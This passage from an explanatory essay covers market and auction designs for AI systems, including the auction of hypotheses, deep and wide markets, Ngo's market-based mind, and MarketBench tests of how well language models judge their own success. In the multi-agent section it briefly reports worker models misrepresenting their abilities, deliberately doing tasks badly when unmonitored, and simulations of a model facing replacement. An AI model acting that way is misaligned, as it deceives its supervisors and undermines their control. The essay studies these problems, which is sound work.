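A second hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average when tested, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too, and raise its estimates to at least 0.49. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must reach at least 0.49 in the long run. The same argument applies to promises of 0.499 and 0.4999, so the agent's average reward must approach 0.5, which it can achieve only by choosing the digit nearly every time. A third hypothesis promises 0.9 for the digit but falls short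 by 0.4 on average, so the agent may keep rejecting it as long as it keeps testing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues use an auction to prove that a program can satisfy the criterion, though the criterion itself doesn't mention a market. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's own allowance adds up without limit over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test.

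"Eventually" can be a very long time. In the paper's example, the i-th hypothesis on the list gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the tenth hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.5, while the highest competing bid stays at 0.4. Starting from nothing, the tenth hypothesis needs about 10¹⁷ rounds to accumulate 0.4 points and win an auction.

A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets their requirements and shortens the wait to about 430 rounds. But the agent's average estimate over those rounds could exceed its average reward by up to 0.15, compared with 0.03 under the first rule. This auction also has no lenders, whereas someone with a good idea and no money in a human market could look for one.

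Like logical induction, the theory gives only long-run guarantees, so it doesn't restrict the agent's first million choices. The agent also aims only for the highest reward from its current choice, ignoring the consequences for later ones. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice each time, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

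Two agents that meet this standard won't necessarily act well together. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs of these agents settle on cooperating nearly all the time. Their theorem also allows pairs that settle into a pattern where each averages barely more than 0.2. Rational members of a group can therefore miss most of the gain from cooperating, no matter how long they practice.

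### Selling the whole state or its parts

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls a market like the kitchen's a deep market, because the whole state of the world passes through a sequence of owners. Even a program that only slices mushrooms has to judge what the entire kitchen is worth, which is difficult for a simple program. The paper proposes a wide market, in which the state consists of separate goods, such as flour, dough and cheese. Each program buys only the goods it uses, and many programs can work at once.

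A program in a wide market can calculate what to offer for an input from the prices of the things it makes. If an extra kilogram of flour lets it make four more pizza bases, and bases sell for 50 cents each, the flour is worth $2 to it. Repeating this calculation from the customers back to the raw materials gives every good a price. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, works similarly. It starts from the error in the output and calculates how much each earlier part contributed to it.

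Both designs cap each program's bids at its wealth, which limits the damage a bad program can do but also holds back a good one that has no money. New programs therefore get an allowance, as in the auction of hypotheses.

A deep market can also have holdouts. An owner that wins the next auction pays its bid to itself, so a rich program could keep the kitchen forever at no cost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small rent at every step. At a rent of 1 per cent of its wealth, an idle owner would lose half its wealth in 69 steps.

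Wide markets need prices at which every program gets the bundle it likes best and nothing is left over. Finding such prices can take an impractical amount of computation, and they may not exist if goods come only in whole units. Suppose one program would pay 3 points for the last ball of dough and the last block of cheese together, but nothing for either alone. Another would pay 2 points for either one, but has no use for both. To keep the second program from buying, each item must cost at least 2 points, and the first program won't pay 4 for the pair. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure finds the prices.

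They also assume that property rights work when the programs can't see the whole state. If two programs each buy half the flour shown on a faulty gauge, it isn't obvious which flour each one owns. In their model, every purchase corresponds to a definite part of the real state, and a program's actions change only the part it owns. The second assumption rules out cases like the noisy workshop next to the doctor, where one party's use of its own property harms another. If programs did interfere with one another, the market would need further contracts.

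The paper proves that for any neural network of a standard kind, some deep market performs the same calculation. The proof turns each layer of the network into a program and gives wealth only to the programs with the right settings. Because someone has to know those settings beforehand, the proof shows that a market can represent a network, but not that it will learn one. The paper also suggests that markets could use more steps on harder problems, and that any part of a system could improve if a trader stood to profit from improving it. The second idea still needs formal results, according to the paper.

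### A mind made of markets, auctions and votes

Ngo, who proposed that groups adopt honest procedures, has sketched a mind that uses a different market or vote for each of three tasks. It forms beliefs about what it will observe through a prediction market, sells control of its actions for a certain number of steps by auction, and decides which outcomes count as valuable by election.

He uses three mechanisms because the tasks differ. A trader can profit by correctly predicting one part of a complicated plan, but carrying out the plan requires control of all its parts, which an auction can give to a single bidder. He uses a vote for values because no later observation will show which of them were right.

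The same traders take part in all three. They earn money by predicting accurately and by taking actions that bring reward or improve the mind's prospects. They spend it on control, votes and the computation needed to work out their trades. The cost of computation gives traders who do similar calculations a reason to merge, much as the cost of using markets gives people a reason to form firms. Ngo calls the model messy, and he doesn't yet know how a merger would work.

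Commenters pointed out ways the parts could undermine one another. A trader that controls actions and also bets on observations could create chaos that only it can predict. A rich trader could vote to reward some easy task and then collect the reward. Ngo answered that other traders would notice the easy reward and bid up the price of control, so the rich trader would have to choose a task that only it could do. The commenter who raised this problem still thought that a trader that already held most of the money could stay in power.

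Ngo accepted that this can happen and didn't think a model should rule it out, because people also get trapped in cults and look for evidence that the cult is right. That is a fair defence of the sketch as a description of human minds, but someone building a system would still need to prevent it, for example by occasionally giving money to other traders, as the allowances do in the auction of hypotheses.

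### Systems of language models

Many AI systems now combine several language models. One model typically divides a task among the others and puts their answers together. The position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares this supervising model to an employer who can't see everything the employees know or do.

Rauba and colleagues identify three sources of private information. A model can process only a limited amount of text, so the supervisor hasn't read everything its workers have. It can't interpret the workers' internal calculations. And it may see none of their reasoning, or only an explanation they wrote afterwards. If the workers also have aims of their own, they may misrepresent their abilities before they get a task, or do it badly when the supervisor can't check. They recommend the remedies that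 economists suggest for firms, such as closer monitoring, rewards that depend on results, and better screening.

The comparison is useful only if the models' aims conflict. Some of the main evidence that they do comes from simulations in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced. If the models share an aim, they are more like Ann and Ben at their food stall, who needed a phone call and would have gained nothing from a bonus scheme. A model may also give a false report about itself because it doesn't know the truth.

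*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models know enough about their own abilities to take part in a market. The paper's theoretical model shows how much this knowledge could be worth. Suppose a solved task is worth $10. A cheap model costs $1 per attempt and can solve half of all tasks, while an expensive one costs $3 and can solve 80 per cent. Whether one model can solve a task is independent of whether the other can.

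| How the task is assigned | Average value after costs |
|---|---|
| Cheap model only | $4.00 |
| Expensive model only | $5.00 |
| Both at once | $5.00 |
| Cheap model first, then the expensive one if it fails | $6.50 |
| Each model knows whether it can solve the task, and the cheapest capable one gets it | $7.30 |

Self-knowledge adds $2.30 to the value of always using the expensive model. But $1.50 of that is available without any self-knowledge, if someone can check the first answer cheaply and send the failures to the other model. (Fradkin and Krishnan don't include this option in their comparison.)

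The researchers gave six models 93 tasks that involved fixing faults in real software. Before each attempt, a model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would use (the small units of text that determine the cost). The researchers then calculated its bid, which was the lowest payment at which it would expect to break even if a failure cost it $2. The model won if its bid was below a price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and it would receive that price if it succeeded.

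| Model | Average stated chance of success | Tasks solved | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved equally many tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions because it was more confident. With a $2 penalty for failure and a top price of $1, a model that put its chance of success below two-thirds could never win. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. The auction was incentive-compatible, so the models had no reason to lie, but such a rule can't extract information that bidders don't have.

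In a follow-up, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model information about its performance on the other tasks. The models' forecasts improved, but their average profit hardly changed, falling from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model's overall success rate corrects its general overconfidence or underconfidence but doesn't identify which tasks it will fail.

On 50 of the tasks, the best single model solved 37, and always choosing the right model for each task would have solved 42, so better assignment could have added at most five. In each auction, a single model bid against a random price, so the experiment did not test competition between models. All six models now have successors, which may predict their own performance more accurately.

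Krishnan also ran an informal test, which he describes in the essay *Why Coase needs Hayek*. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and compared three arrangements. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a central planner divided each task among three workers, then criticised and revised the result. In the third, three models bid for each task, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and the system tracked each model's reputation.

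| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Average score on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Central planner | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The planner cost four times as much as the market and scored lower. The planner did best on a coding task that divided neatly into parts, while the single model did best on code that needed one consistent design. The market sent most of the coding work to one model, and in 4 of its 15 coding runs no model took the job.

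Krishnan warns that the sample is small, and the market's lead in reasoning depended heavily on a probability problem that only the market solved. With five reasoning tasks, a 10-point difference on that problem alone would produce the whole 2-point lead over the single model.

He attributes part of the market's success to letting another model try again after a bad first answer. That fits the earlier calculation, in which checking the cheap model's answer and retrying gave most of the benefit of self-knowledge. Measuring what bidding adds would require giving the single model and the planner the same judge and the same chance to retry.
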